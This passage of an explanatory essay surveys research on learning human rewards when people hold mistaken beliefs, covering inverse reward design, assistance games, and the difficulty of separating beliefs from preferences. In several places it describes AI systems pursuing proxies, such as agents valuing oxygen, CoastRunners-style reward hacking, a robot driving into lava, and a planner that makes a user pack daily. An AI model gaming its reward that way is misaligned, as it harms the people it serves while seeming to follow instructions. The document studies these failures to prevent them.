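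A learner that leaves out the person's forecast has to explain such choices by what she enjoys. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) proves that when each clip shows a single step, the common method learns the person's forecast and treats it as her reward. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of her forecast and her reward. OpenAI's early agents showed signs of this when they learned the submarine game Seaquest from human feedback. They came to value oxygen, which a player needs only to stay alive.

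Treating a means as valuable in itself may do no harm in a game, and can even speed up learning, but in some situations the result is disastrous. Suppose a woman repeats a cycle of 100 ordinary days worth 0 each, a day of packing worth −1, and a day of holiday worth 20. She packs only because a holiday follows. If a learner gives packing itself a reward of 1, an AI that plans her days will have her pack every day, because under the learned reward this earns 1 a day, while the whole cycle averages 21 ÷ 102, or about 0.21. Her actual reward is then −1 a day, when the cycle would have given her about 0.19.

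This example has the same structure as the one Marklund and colleagues analyse. They prove that if the learned reward includes any fixed share of the forecast, however small, the AI will choose the worst possible plan when the final reward is large and rare enough. The theorem covers only this structure, but they expect similar trouble wherever a good outcome is rare and an unpleasant step towards it is easy to repeat. The woman in the example has no false beliefs, since a holiday does follow packing. A learner can therefore go badly wrong by ignoring even true beliefs, much as De Font-Reaulx's imagined AI kept booking flu vaccinations after the virus had died out.

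### Separating a goal from a forecast

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* proposes a learner that includes the forecast in the score of each clip:

Score = r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + V(s_T)

Each r is the reward for taking action *a* in situation *s*. V is the person's estimate of how much reward will follow from the clip's final situation. The learner fits r and V to her choices, on the assumption that she usually chooses the clip with the higher score.

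This learner can use the data to tell r and V apart because r counts at every step of a clip and V counts only at the end. If two clips end in the same situation, V is the same for both, so any preference between them must come from r. In chess, a person may nearly always prefer clips in which her side captures the queen. The learner can attribute this preference to V, since she thinks capturing the queen leads to a win, and conclude that she cares only about winning.

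According to the paper's main theorem, this works whether or not her forecasts are accurate. Suppose she prefers one clip to another exactly when she would prefer the future she imagines following from it. Then, for any r and V that together fit all her preferences, r ranks complete futures correctly. One condition is that she expects the effects of each clip to fade eventually.

The paper's simulation of two people with the same goal but different beliefs shows how much data this might take. Both want a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid, but only one knows that it can't pass through the walls. The learner needed roughly 15,000 choices from each person to reduce its typical error to 0.1, on a scale from 0 for the least rewarding square to 1 for the most rewarding. At the pace of the person who taught the backflip, each would need about 17 hours to make those choices.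 Learning was slower when the forecasts had more influence on the choices, and faster when both clips ended in the same square.

The method also depends on how people choose. Someone may judge each move by how far it falls short of the best move she can think of, instead of adding up rewards and a forecast. If she is wrong about how the world works, her idea of the best move will be wrong too, and the learner will build her mistake into r. The simulated people followed the assumed rule exactly, so the results don't show how closely real people follow it.

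Unlike Lang and Forré's method, the one in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* doesn't need to know the person's beliefs in advance, because it infers her forecasts from her choices. To do this, it must assume that she sees what happens in each clip correctly and can be wrong only about what comes next. That assumption fails for the robot hand's evaluators, who were wrong about the clip itself. The paper suggests combining its approach with that of Lang and colleagues in future work.

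## Does inverse reward design already model beliefs?

When a designer writes a reward function instead of having an AI learn one from people's choices, what she writes also depends on her beliefs. The designers who rewarded points in CoastRunners presumably expected that a boat collecting points would also finish the race. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an AI should treat a written reward function as evidence of what its designer wanted, given the situations she had in mind. If that counts as modelling her beliefs, alignment researchers have been doing it since at least 2017.

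### The robot and the lava

Alice is building a robot that has to reach a target. She expects it to cross grass and dirt, so she writes a reward function that favours short routes and penalises grass. This *proxy reward* stands in for her *true reward*, which would cover everything she cares about. When the robot is deployed, it comes across lava. The proxy doesn't penalise lava because Alice never thought of it, so a robot that follows the proxy literally may drive into the lava.

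Inverse reward design assumes that Alice probably chose a proxy that works well, by her true reward, in the environment she had in mind:

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × E[w\* · φ(ξ)])

Here ξ is a trajectory and φ(ξ) lists its features, such as how many squares of grass the robot crosses. The true reward gives each feature a weight, listed in w\*, and w\* · φ(ξ) is the weighted sum of the features. The proxy's weights are w̃, and M̃ is the environment Alice had in mind. E is the average over the trajectories the robot would take in M̃ if it followed the proxy. This is the softmax rule from the umbrella example, applied to a choice between reward functions. Like α there, β sets how reliably Alice picks a good one.

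The robot then works backwards to the true reward:

P(w\* = w | w̃, M̃) ∝ [exp(β × w · φ̃) / Z̃(w)] × P(w)

P(w) is the probability of the weights *w* before the robot sees the proxy, and φ̃ is the list of average feature values that the proxy produces in M̃. Z̃(w) is the sum of the same exponential over all the proxies Alice might have written. Dividing the exponential by Z̃(w) gives the probability that she would have written this proxy if *w* were her true reward.

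Suppose M̃ has two routes to the target, one over four squares of dirt and one over two squares of grass. Each square of dirt costs 1. The robot doesn't know whether grass costs Alice 1 or 3 a square, or whether an unfamiliar red terrain is worth −20 or +20 to her. It starts by treating all four combinations as equally likely. Alice could write a proxy that sends the robot over the dirt or one that sends it over the grass, and she writes the first. With β = 1, the formula gives:

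| Value of grass | Value of red terrain | Probability that she writes this proxy | Probability that this is her true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −20 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| −3 | +20 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| −1 | −20 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| −1 | +20 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The robot is now fairly sure that Alice dislikes grass (0.88). The probability that she dislikes the red terrain is still 0.5, because M̃ contains no red terrain and so her proxy gives no evidence about it.

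In the real world, the direct route crosses two squares of dirt and one red square, and the way round crosses five squares of dirt. On average the red square is worth 0, so a robot that maximised expected reward would score the direct route at −2 and the way round at −5, and would drive into the lava. Averaging discards the uncertainty that the robot has just worked out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a cautious rule instead:

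ξ\* = argmax_ξ minᵢ (wᵢ · φ(ξ))

The wᵢ are sets of weights drawn from the posterior. The robot finds each route's lowest score under any of these sets, then takes the route whose lowest score is highest. The direct route could score as low as −22. The way round scores −5 whatever the red terrain is worth, so the robot goes round.

The robot would also avoid the red terrain if it were gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and suggest the robot could ask the designer about whatever the proxy leaves uncertain.

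"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method on simulated grid maps called Lavaland. The designer's maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and in the test maps 5% of the squares were lava. In one version, two sensors agreed about every terrain in the designer's maps but disagreed about lava, which one of them read as the target. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 raw numbers for each square. Robots that combined inverse reward design with cautious planning touched lava substantially less often than robots that followed the proxy literally. Both did worse when a classifier labelled every square as dirt, grass or target beforehand, because it labelled some of the lava as target.

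No human designer took part in the experiments, and in the simpler tests the program picked the proxy at random. The results therefore show that caution helps when a designer has overlooked something and the robot knows exactly which environment she had in mind, but not what real designers overlook.

### Alice's beliefs in the formula

Inverse reward design does model beliefs, in the sense that it uses them to interpret what someone wrote. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define M̃ as the environment in which the designer believes the robot will work. The average E depends on her belief about how the robot will behave once it has the proxy. Both beliefs affect what the robot infers, since leaving out lava means something different if the designer had pictured lava than if she hadn't.

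However, inverse reward design doesn't infer the designer's beliefs. It takes her environment as an input. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) also lists the proxy, the set of proxies she could have chosen and the robot's response to each as known. This is fairly reasonable in a laboratory, because the engineers still have the maps they tested the robot on.

But Alice may not notice everything on her test map. Suppose the map contained the red shortcut and she overlooked it. The robot would assume she knew it would take the shortcut and deliberately left out a penalty. With the numbers above, its estimate of the probability that she dislikes the red terrain would fall from 0.5 to less than one in ten million, and even a cautious robot would drive in. The opposite mistake does less damage here. If Alice had thought about lava and knew her robot was heatproof, a robot that assumed she hadn't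 thought about it would only take a longer route.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies this kind of error more generally. Its example is a shopper who buys expensive peanuts because she didn't notice the cheaper packet, much like Rane and colleagues' shopper. Freedman and colleagues simulated several kinds of mistake a robot can make about which options a person considered. The median mistake caused no loss, because the robot still chose an equally good route. The worst losses came when the person had missed the best option and the robot had also left out some that she did consider. In the extreme case, a robot can infer the opposite of what the person wants.

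Some later methods make the designer's environment easier to pin down, or avoid relying on it. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate proxy for each environment, and the robot combines them using the formula from inverse reward design. Because she considers one environment at a time, she is more likely to have that environment in mind. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the designer's proxy but asks people to compare the behaviour it produces with that of a reference system, and corrects the proxy where it scored bad behaviour too highly. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains an AI to do well across a set of plausible proxies. The two newer methods are designed to limit the damage from a bad proxy, whatever caused it, without working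 out what the designer believed.

### Users who are wrong about the robot

In inverse reward design, Alice can forget about lava, but she correctly predicts what her robot will do on dirt and grass. Ordinary users, by contrast, often misjudge what a machine can do. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) makes these mistaken beliefs central to the problem.

In their example, a woman asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The quickest plan uses the stale leaves at the bottom of the cupboard, but she wants the good ones and hasn't asked for them. She does say that she expects the robot to fetch the ladder, climb it, take down the good leaves and brew them. She doesn't know that the robot can't climb ladders. The robot can't follow her plan, but the plan is still good evidence that she wants the good leaves.

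The robot has a model of what she believes about it, and uses this model as follows:

1. It simulates her plan as she imagines it, and lists everything that would be true at the end: the tea is made, the leaves are good, the ladder has moved, and so on. Her real goal must be some part of this list.
2. If it can bring about the whole list in its own way, it does so without asking anything.
3. Otherwise it asks her about items on the list, one at a time ("would you mind if I didn't use the ladder?"), starting with those whose answers it expects to be most useful.
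4. It stops when it finds a plan that achieves everything she has confirmed and everything it hasn't yet asked about, or when what she has confirmed turns out to be impossible.

To choose its questions, the robot estimates how likely each item *f* is to be part of her goal:

P(f is in the goal) ∝ exp(−β × |C(her plan) − C(best plan for f)|)

C is the number of steps in a plan. The "best plan for *f*" is the shortest one that, in her model of the robot, achieves both what she asked for and *f*. Her plan is oddly long for someone who only wants tea but about right for someone who wants it made with the good leaves, so that item gets a high probability.

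The robot asked an average of 4.2 questions in the tea example. Mechergui and Sreedharan also tested the method on 25 standard planning problems, comparing it with asking about every item. The robot needed no questions in 13 of them. In the other 12, the reduction varied widely. For example, the number of questions fell from 55 to about 29 in one problem, but only from 7 to 6.4 in another.

The researchers gave each simulated user in these tests false beliefs by deleting random details from the true description of the task, and then gave the robot a complete copy of the altered description. So this work no longer assumes that the user understands the robot, but it still assumes that the robot knows what she believes.

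In their next paper, *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) argue directly against inverse reward design. They describe a robot with two switches, one leading to a safe outcome and the other to an unsafe one. Its supervisor has mixed up the two, so any reward that looks right to her makes the robot press the unsafe switch. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that there may be no single "true" reward that works both under her beliefs and in reality, and that this rules out methods like inverse reward design.

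That conclusion seems too strong. In their setup, the robot earns rewards only for actions, and it can't act once it has reached an outcome, so the supervisor can reward only pressing a switch. If she could reward the safe outcome itself, the same reward would work in both worlds. Her basic preference is for safety, and she prefers one switch only because she falsely believes it leads there. Inverse reward design could at least include the possibility that she wants safety, provided M̃ was her mistaken picture of the switches and not the real wiring. The example is therefore a better reason to get M̃ right than to abandon the method.

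The paper also compares the two approaches in simulated mazes and similar tasks. Mechergui and Sreedharan's robot asked between 1 and 14 questions on average, depending on the task, and never did anything the user wanted it to avoid. A modified version of inverse reward design broke about 1 to 6 of the user's expectations. But this version couldn't ask questions, and they had removed its posterior calculation, so the comparison mainly shows that asking questions helps. Mechergui and Sreedharan suggest that a robot could first learn what the user believes about the world, with methods like the one Reddy and colleagues used for Lunar Lander.

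### Can a person be wrong about her own reward?

Designers can also avoid writing a reward function altogether. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes the best-known assistance game, in which a person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). The state of the world is *s*, the person's and the robot's actions are a_H and a_R, and θ describes what the person wants. The person knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability for each possible θ and learns more by watching her.

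Because the person and the robot share a reward, she has a reason to teach it. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one of each is worth 1.00. But if she makes two staples, the robot infers that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In simulated navigation tasks, a person who chose her demonstration to teach the robot also got better results than one who simply did the task as well as possible.

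Most of the beliefs in this game are the robot's beliefs about what the person wants. The person has no false beliefs. She knows her own preferences, sees the state of the world, and knows how likely the robot considers each θ at the start. The game can't represent someone like A, who buys a supplement because of a mistaken probability, so the robot would have to explain A's purchases by what A wants.

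*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption that people know what they like. In its example, a person tries out ways to arrange her desk and learns how much she likes each one only by using it. If her first try at a good arrangement happens to go badly, she may abandon it, and a robot that takes her most frequent choice to be her favourite can then keep giving her a worse one permanently. A robot that models her as still learning sometimes sets up an arrangement she has neglected, so that she can find out whether she likes it. This is a limited model of beliefs about oneself, because it covers what someone has yet to learn about her tastes but not, say, a conviction that she could never stick to an exercise plan.

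Most later work has extended the game in other directions. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) lets both players see only part of the world, so the person can be ignorant of some facts. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) scales the game up to building houses in Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, though the builder always has the blueprint. With a simulated builder, the assistant raised the completed share of the house from 71% to 80% and cut the builder's actions from 200 to 158. It also reduced the work of real players. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), the person's preferences can change from one round to the next. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the person still knows the objective and shares the robot's starting probabilities.

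### "Find me a cheaper pension"

A request to a chatbot is a kind of proxy reward. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) makes the comparison explicitly, with the prompt as the proxy and the user's unstated intention as the true reward. Suppose a woman with $100,000 in a pension asks an assistant to find her a cheaper one. She thinks that all pensions invest in much the same way and differ only in their fees. In fact she could choose between these:

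| Pension | Growth before fees | Yearly fee | Value after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her present fund | 5% | 1.0% | $219,000 |
| A similar fund | 5% | 0.3% | $251,000 |
| A cash fund | 2% | 0.1% | $146,000 |

The figures are invented and ignore new contributions and market fluctuations. Following her request literally would put her in the cash fund and leave her $73,000 worse off than if she had never asked.

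Inverse reward design handles this well if M̃ is the range of pensions she had in mind. Among pensions that all grow at 5%, someone who wants the most money in retirement would ask for the lowest fee, and so would someone who simply hates paying fees, so her request is consistent with either motive. The similar fund is better than her present one in both cases, so a cautious assistant would recommend it. Likewise, if she believes that pensions can't lose money, her asking for a cheap one is no evidence of how much risk she would accept.

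But nobody gives the assistant M̃. Unlike Alice's maps, which are on file, this woman's idea of the pension market is in her head. She might be close to retirement, know that cash grows slowly, and want it anyway. She may also be wrong about what she pays now. If she thinks her fee is a flat $50 a year when it is $1,000, the similar fund's $300 will look to her like a price rise. Like the supervisor with the switches, she would then see the right result as a failure.

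Caution is also less useful here than in the lava example, because the robot could take a safe route around the lava, whereas leaving this woman in her present fund costs her $32,000.

Language models fill in some of what people leave unsaid. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to the way listeners do this. Someone who hears that "some of the apples are red" usually infers that some aren't, since otherwise the speaker would have said "all". *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) tested three language models on incomplete building instructions. When the speaker expected listeners to fill the gaps from context, the models did so between 89% and 98% of the time. When the speaker meant her words literally, they still tended to choose the reading that context suggested, but less consistently. An assistant with the same habit might guess well for a typical pension customer but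 badly for an unusual one.

*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) extends assistance games to keep track of several possible goals during a conversation. The system writes these goals as ordinary sentences, so a shopper's "buy cake ingredients" can become "vanilla cake for 12" and later gain "no dairy". It ranks the candidates and can ask about the doubtful ones. But it represents only what the shopper wants, not what she believes about the shop or its prices. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2024) treats what a user says as evidence of her goal, much as Evans and colleagues' program treated actions. But what she says also depends on her beliefs. A woman who wants the most money in retirement will ask for a "cheaper" pension if she thinks only fees differ, and probably not otherwise.

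In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) provide the closest test of the pension problem. They describe a banking chatbot whose user asks it to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot instead pays immediately from her current account, leaving her with overdraft fees. To study such cases, they gave language models planning problems in which the user had stated only some of her goals. The models also saw the plan she expected and were told to name all her goals. None asked a question unprompted, which isn't surprising given that instruction.

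The researchers then had the models ask questions, with another language model playing the user. In a block-stacking task, the share of problems that Google's Gemma model got completely right rose from 13% to 42%. In a task about planetary rovers, the share for Alibaba's Qwen fell from 52% to 37%. After asking questions, the models more often added goals the user didn't have. Part of the problem was the simulated user, which sometimes gave wrong answers and sometimes simply listed the goals, leaving little to infer. The models were also fairly small, and stronger ones may do better. But all of them had a full description of the user's beliefs, which the pension assistant would have to find out for itself.

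## Can beliefs and preferences be told apart from the evidence?

An assistant has to infer what its user believes from what she does and says. A well-known result in decision theory implies that her choices alone leave her beliefs *underdetermined*, meaning that however many choices the assistant observes, several sets of beliefs, each paired with suitable preferences, will explain them equally well.

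### Why no choice reveals the difference

Start from the formula for expected utility, EU(a) = Σₛ P(s) × U(a, s), and pick any positive number k(s) for each state. Multiply the probability of each state by its k(s), and divide every utility in that state by the same k(s). The new probabilities may not add up to 1, so divide them all by their total, K = Σₛ P(s) × k(s). The new expected utility is:

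EU′(a) = Σₛ [P(s) × k(s) / K] × [U(a, s) / k(s)] = EU(a) / K

The two k(s) cancel in every state, so each act's expected utility is its old value divided by K, and the acts keep their order. A person with the new beliefs and utilities would make the same choice as a person with the old ones from any set of options, including gambles. Occasional mistakes wouldn't distinguish them either, because the softmax rule gives the same probabilities as before if K is 1, and a different α makes up for any other K.

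The walker who thinks the chance of rain is 0.6 originally has a utility of 5 for carrying the umbrella in any weather, and 0 in rain or 10 in sunshine for leaving it. If k is 0.5 for rain and 1.75 for sunshine, her chance of rain becomes 0.3. Carrying the umbrella is then worth 10 in rain and 2.86 in sunshine, and leaving it is worth 0 and 5.71. The expected utilities are still 5 for carrying it and 4 for leaving it. So a walker who takes her umbrella may expect rain, or she may doubt that it will rain but care much more about what happens if it does.

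The supplement buyers need a little more care. A and B would both pay up to $50, but a side bet could tell them apart. Suppose a test can show at the end of the month whether the supplement worked, and a shop sells tickets that pay $1 if it did. A would pay up to 50 cents for a ticket and B only 10. The rescaling argument produces a third buyer, C, whom no bet can separate from A. (Here k is 0.2 if the supplement works and 1.8 if it doesn't.)

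| | User A | User B | User C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance the user gives the supplement of working | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Value of avoiding the illness, in units of well-being | 100 | 500 | 500 |
| Value of a dollar if the supplement works | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Value of a dollar if it doesn't | 1 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Most the user would pay for the supplement | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Most the user would pay for a ticket | $0.50 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

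C shares B's belief but behaves exactly like A. The difference between A and C matters once an assistant gives advice based on the true chance of 0.1. At $40, A should stop buying, while C already has the right figure and should continue.

### Is a dollar always worth the same?

C is unusual because a dollar matters nine times as much to C in a month when the supplement works as in a month when it doesn't. The statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, the standard account of how choices reveal beliefs, excludes people like C by assumption. *Local Expected Utility in Infinite Dimensions* (2026) explains that the theory has one term for a person's taste for each consequence and another for her beliefs about which state will occur. The taste does not depend on the state. If a dollar is worth the same in every state, k(s) must also be the same in every state, so only one set of probabilities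 fits her choices. The price she would pay for a ticket then reveals what she believes.

Choices can't show whether the assumption of constant values is true. A's constant-value description fits C's choices perfectly and is still wrong about C. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) makes the general point that testing whether the constant-value description is the real one takes evidence beyond choices. The economist Edi Karni has even argued that Savage's axioms are compatible with values that depend on the state.

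How much a person values money often depends on health. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, describes a woman whose husband is paralysed and who privately gives him a 10% chance of recovering within a year. She would enjoy extra money more if he were well enough to share it. If a dollar would be worth twice as much to her in that case, she would pay up to 18 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if he recovers. An observer who assumed, as Savage did, that a dollar is worth the same to her either way would conclude that she gives him an 18% chance. If a dollar would be worth nine times as much, the observer would conclude that she gives him a 50% chance.

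The economist Robert Aumann put a similar case to Savage in a letter. Savage replied that the problem was serious, but "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along". Jacques Drèze, Karni and others have since proposed remedies, but none has become standard. Some of Karni's methods come closer to a person's true beliefs as the sums at stake grow without limit, so a researcher would have to offer very large payments or use hypothetical ones.

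An assistant meant to replace the woman's mistaken probability with a better one needs to separate her beliefs from her preferences, because its advice depends on how much of her behaviour came from that probability. Some theorists reply that the distinction doesn't matter, since every version of her beliefs predicts the same choices. They are right about a program that only has to predict or imitate her.

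### People who don't choose well

So far we have assumed that people maximise expected utility. Real people often don't, and allowing for this makes the problem much worse. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which is whatever turns her wants into actions, including her biases. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Here are five explanations of why a walker leaves her umbrella at home.

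| Explanation | What she wants | How her wants lead to her actions |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | To stay dry with her hands free | She expects sunshine and picks the best option |
| Indifferent | Nothing | She would do the same whatever she wanted |
| Greedy | To do exactly what she does, for its own sake | She always takes the most rewarding next step |
| Anti-greedy | To avoid doing exactly what she does | She always takes the least rewarding next step |
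| Reversed | To get wet with her hands full | She picks the option that is worst for her |

A false belief can lead a person to act against her own preferences, just as perverse planning can. A woman who takes an umbrella may want to stay dry, or she may want to get wet and believe that umbrellas attract rain.

Choosing the simplest explanation of the walker's behaviour doesn't distinguish what she wants from its exact opposite. Mindermann and Armstrong measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. Any explanation has to reproduce all of her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy explanations add only a line or two to that description, so they are among the shortest possible. The reversed explanation is the reasonable one with two minus signs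 added, so it is about as short.

Mindermann and Armstrong also argue, but don't prove, that the reasonable explanation is longer than the three degenerate ones because it has to record the size of each of her biases. The results hold only for programming languages that can briefly express operations such as "take the largest", as ordinary languages can.

More observation doesn't help, since the proofs already assume that the AI can predict everything she will ever do. But nobody seriously thinks the walker wants to get wet. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people rule this out by making assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. People must share many of these "normative assumptions", because they often agree in their judgements of one another. So the result counts against any attempt to infer beliefs or preferences from behaviour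 without such assumptions, but not against an AI whose assumptions are right.

### How much harm a wrong assumption does

A model is *misspecified* if its assumptions exclude the process that really produced the data. In an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans give several examples in which the wrong assumption is about what someone knows. A woman walks to a café that has already closed. A program that assumes she knew it was closed will infer that she wanted a walk and not a drink. Another person takes a drug that is widely known to be ineffective. He may wrongly believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want its side effects. A helpful assistant would show him the evidence in the first case, label his bottles in the second, and leave him alone in the third.

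A program can predict behavior well and still make such errors. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A program based on the assumption that she enjoys boring tasks will be right on 99% of the days. One that accounts for her goal but gets some detail of it wrong may score lower, in which case a developer choosing by accuracy would pick the wrong program.

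Two papers by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate examine how much such errors affect what a learner infers. The standard methods of inverse reinforcement learning assume a rule for how the person chooses (such as the softmax rule), a discount factor, and rules for how actions change the world. The earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), found that a learner using the softmax rule can still rank plans as the person would, however wrong its value for α. But if the discount factor or the rules of the world are wrong, the learner can no longer be sure of doing so. Skalse and Abate expected small errors to do little damage.

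The later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), contradicts that expectation. It measures the distance between two reward functions from 0 to 1, where 0 means they rank all plans alike, 1 means they rank them in opposite orders, and 0.5 means roughly that they are unrelated. With any error in the discount factor or the rules, however small, the learner has no guarantee of getting closer than 0.5 to the true reward function.

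In one of their examples, an agent on slippery ground that tries to step right goes straight right, up and right, or down and right, with equal chances. One reward function might give it 1 for each of these moves. Another might give −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. Stepping right is worth 1 on average under both, so the agent behaves the same way. On firm ground, however, the first function favours going right and the second favours going left. A learner that wrongly assumes the ground is firm may see the agent step right and infer the opposite of its real reward.

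Skalse and Abate write about the real rules of an environment, but people act on the rules they believe in. A learner that is slightly wrong about someone's beliefs is therefore in the same position as one that is slightly wrong about the rules. Even the discount factor is partly a belief, because savers weight next year's well-being by how likely they think they are to live to see it. Suppose a saver's discount factor is 0.90. Adding 90 to a plan's payoff now and subtracting 100 from its payoff next year would leave its value to her unchanged, since 0.90 × 100 is 90. A learner that assumes 0.95 would count the same change as a loss of 5. If the amounts were a thousand times larger, it would count a loss of 5,000, and her behaviour would still look the same.

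These are worst cases, and they depend on rewards that few people have. For A, if the assistant puts the belief at 0.45 when it is 0.5, it will infer that avoiding the illness is worth $111 instead of $100, which is a modest error. The error stays small because the assistant also assumes that a useless supplement is worth nothing. Without that assumption, A's purchases would also fit someone who would pay $1,000 to *have* the illness and gets $909 worth of pleasure from pills that don't work. Skalse and Abate suggest avoiding their results by limiting the possible rewards, but warn that the true reward must be among those that remain. Lang and colleagues' more encouraging result about small errors also applies only when no such ambiguity is left.

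### Asking for probabilities

The most direct remedy is to ask people what they believe. In *Measuring Expectations* (2004), the economist Charles Manski argued for collecting people's own probabilities in surveys, so that researchers don't have to deduce them from choices. Delavande did this with contraception. If A answers 0.5 and C answers 0.1, the assistant knows P for each of them. It can then infer their utilities from their choices, except for differences that don't affect which act is best.

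This assumes that a person has a probability to report, reports it honestly, and acts on it. Any of these assumptions can fail. Some of the Dominican boys couldn't answer Jensen's questions. A patient may tell an assistant that he is sure to recover because he wants to sound brave, while putting his affairs in order. Still, these are ordinary measurement problems. A survey answer with some error in it narrows the possibilities a great deal, whereas no number of further purchases would distinguish A from C.

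Economists often pay people for accurate answers, but the payment can change the choice they are asking about. A gym member who earns money for correctly forecasting her visits has a reason to pick an easy number, such as zero, and stay at home. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) shows when a researcher can reward this kind of forecast without changing what the person decides. This is always possible when the world has only two possible states, but impossible for some questions when there are more.

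Payments also bring back the problem of the paralysed man's wife, since a reward for accuracy is a bet. Tsakas has a way round this. Suppose her husband is in a drug trial, and she knows he has a 0.5 chance of being on the placebo. A researcher asks her how likely it is that he had the placebo if he recovers, and how likely if he doesn't. Each question concerns only one state of his health, so it doesn't matter that money is worth more to her in one state than in the other.

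Say she answers 0.2 and 0.6. If *r* is her overall chance that he recovers, her answers have to average out to the 0.5 she started with:

0.2 × r + 0.6 × (1 − r) = 0.5, so r = 0.25

Her probability that he recovers *and* had the placebo is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Dividing this by 0.5, the probability that he had the placebo, gives 0.1, her probability that he recovers on the placebo, and so without any new drug. If there is no trial, the researcher can tell her that a doctor has predicted a recovery and that this doctor has a 50% chance of being a charlatan.

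The method replaces Savage's assumption with the milder assumption that the wife won't care which pill her husband took once she knows how he is. Tsakas acknowledges that this assumption can't be tested from the wife's choices either. The method also requires her to reason correctly about conditional probabilities, or the researcher to know how she goes wrong. It would be hard to use in an everyday assistant, because few people would answer such questions just to choose a vitamin.

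### Watching what people do after they learn something

New information changes a person's beliefs but may leave her preferences unchanged. An assistant could therefore try to tell the two apart by comparing her choices before and after she learns a fact. Whether this works depends on the kind of fact.

Suppose a new study finds a result that is twice as likely if the supplement works as if it doesn't. A's probability that it works rises from 0.5 to 0.67, and B's and C's rise from 0.1 to 0.18. A would now pay $67 for a month's supply and B would pay $91, so we can use the study to tell A from B. But C would also pay $67. A person who updates her beliefs correctly multiplies her probabilities by the same factors whatever they were to begin with, so the k(s) cancel as before, and we can never tell A from C using evidence that only shifts the odds.

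The assistant can learn more from a fact that replaces the old belief altogether. If all three are told that the true chance is 0.1 and believe it, A will pay only $10, while B and C will still pay $50. The assistant can then conclude that A, unlike C, had been too hopeful.

The assumption is that people believe the facts they are given and that hearing them changes nothing else. Suppose A only half believed the figure, as the Dominican boys did, and settled on 0.3. An assistant that took A to believe 0.1 would infer that avoiding the illness was worth $300 to A, three times the real amount. Behaviour can also change without any new facts, as it did after the quiz in Cameroon. It is safer to combine the two remedies by asking for people's probabilities before and after giving them the facts, as Jensen did.

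### Decisions made in doubt

Uncertainty about outcomes makes it possible to confuse a person's beliefs with her preferences, but *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) shows that it can also make her preferences easier to learn. Everybody would release a traveller whose test proves that he doesn't have a dangerous disease, so an observer learns nothing about the person deciding. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, her decision shows how she weighs his freedom against other people's safety.

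They study repeated yes-or-no decisions, such as whether an emergency doctor treats a patient for a heart attack. Let *c* be the loss from treating someone who isn't having one, and 1 − *c* the loss from failing to treat someone who is. The best rule is to treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least *c*, so an observer who sees many patients can estimate *c* by finding the probability at which the doctor starts to treat. If it is 0.2, then a missed heart attack is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 times as bad to her as an unnecessary treatment. The more patients there are with probabilities close to 0.2, the fewer decisions the observer needs to see to estimate *c*. If every diagnosis were certain, the doctor's decisions would fit any *c* between 0 and 1.

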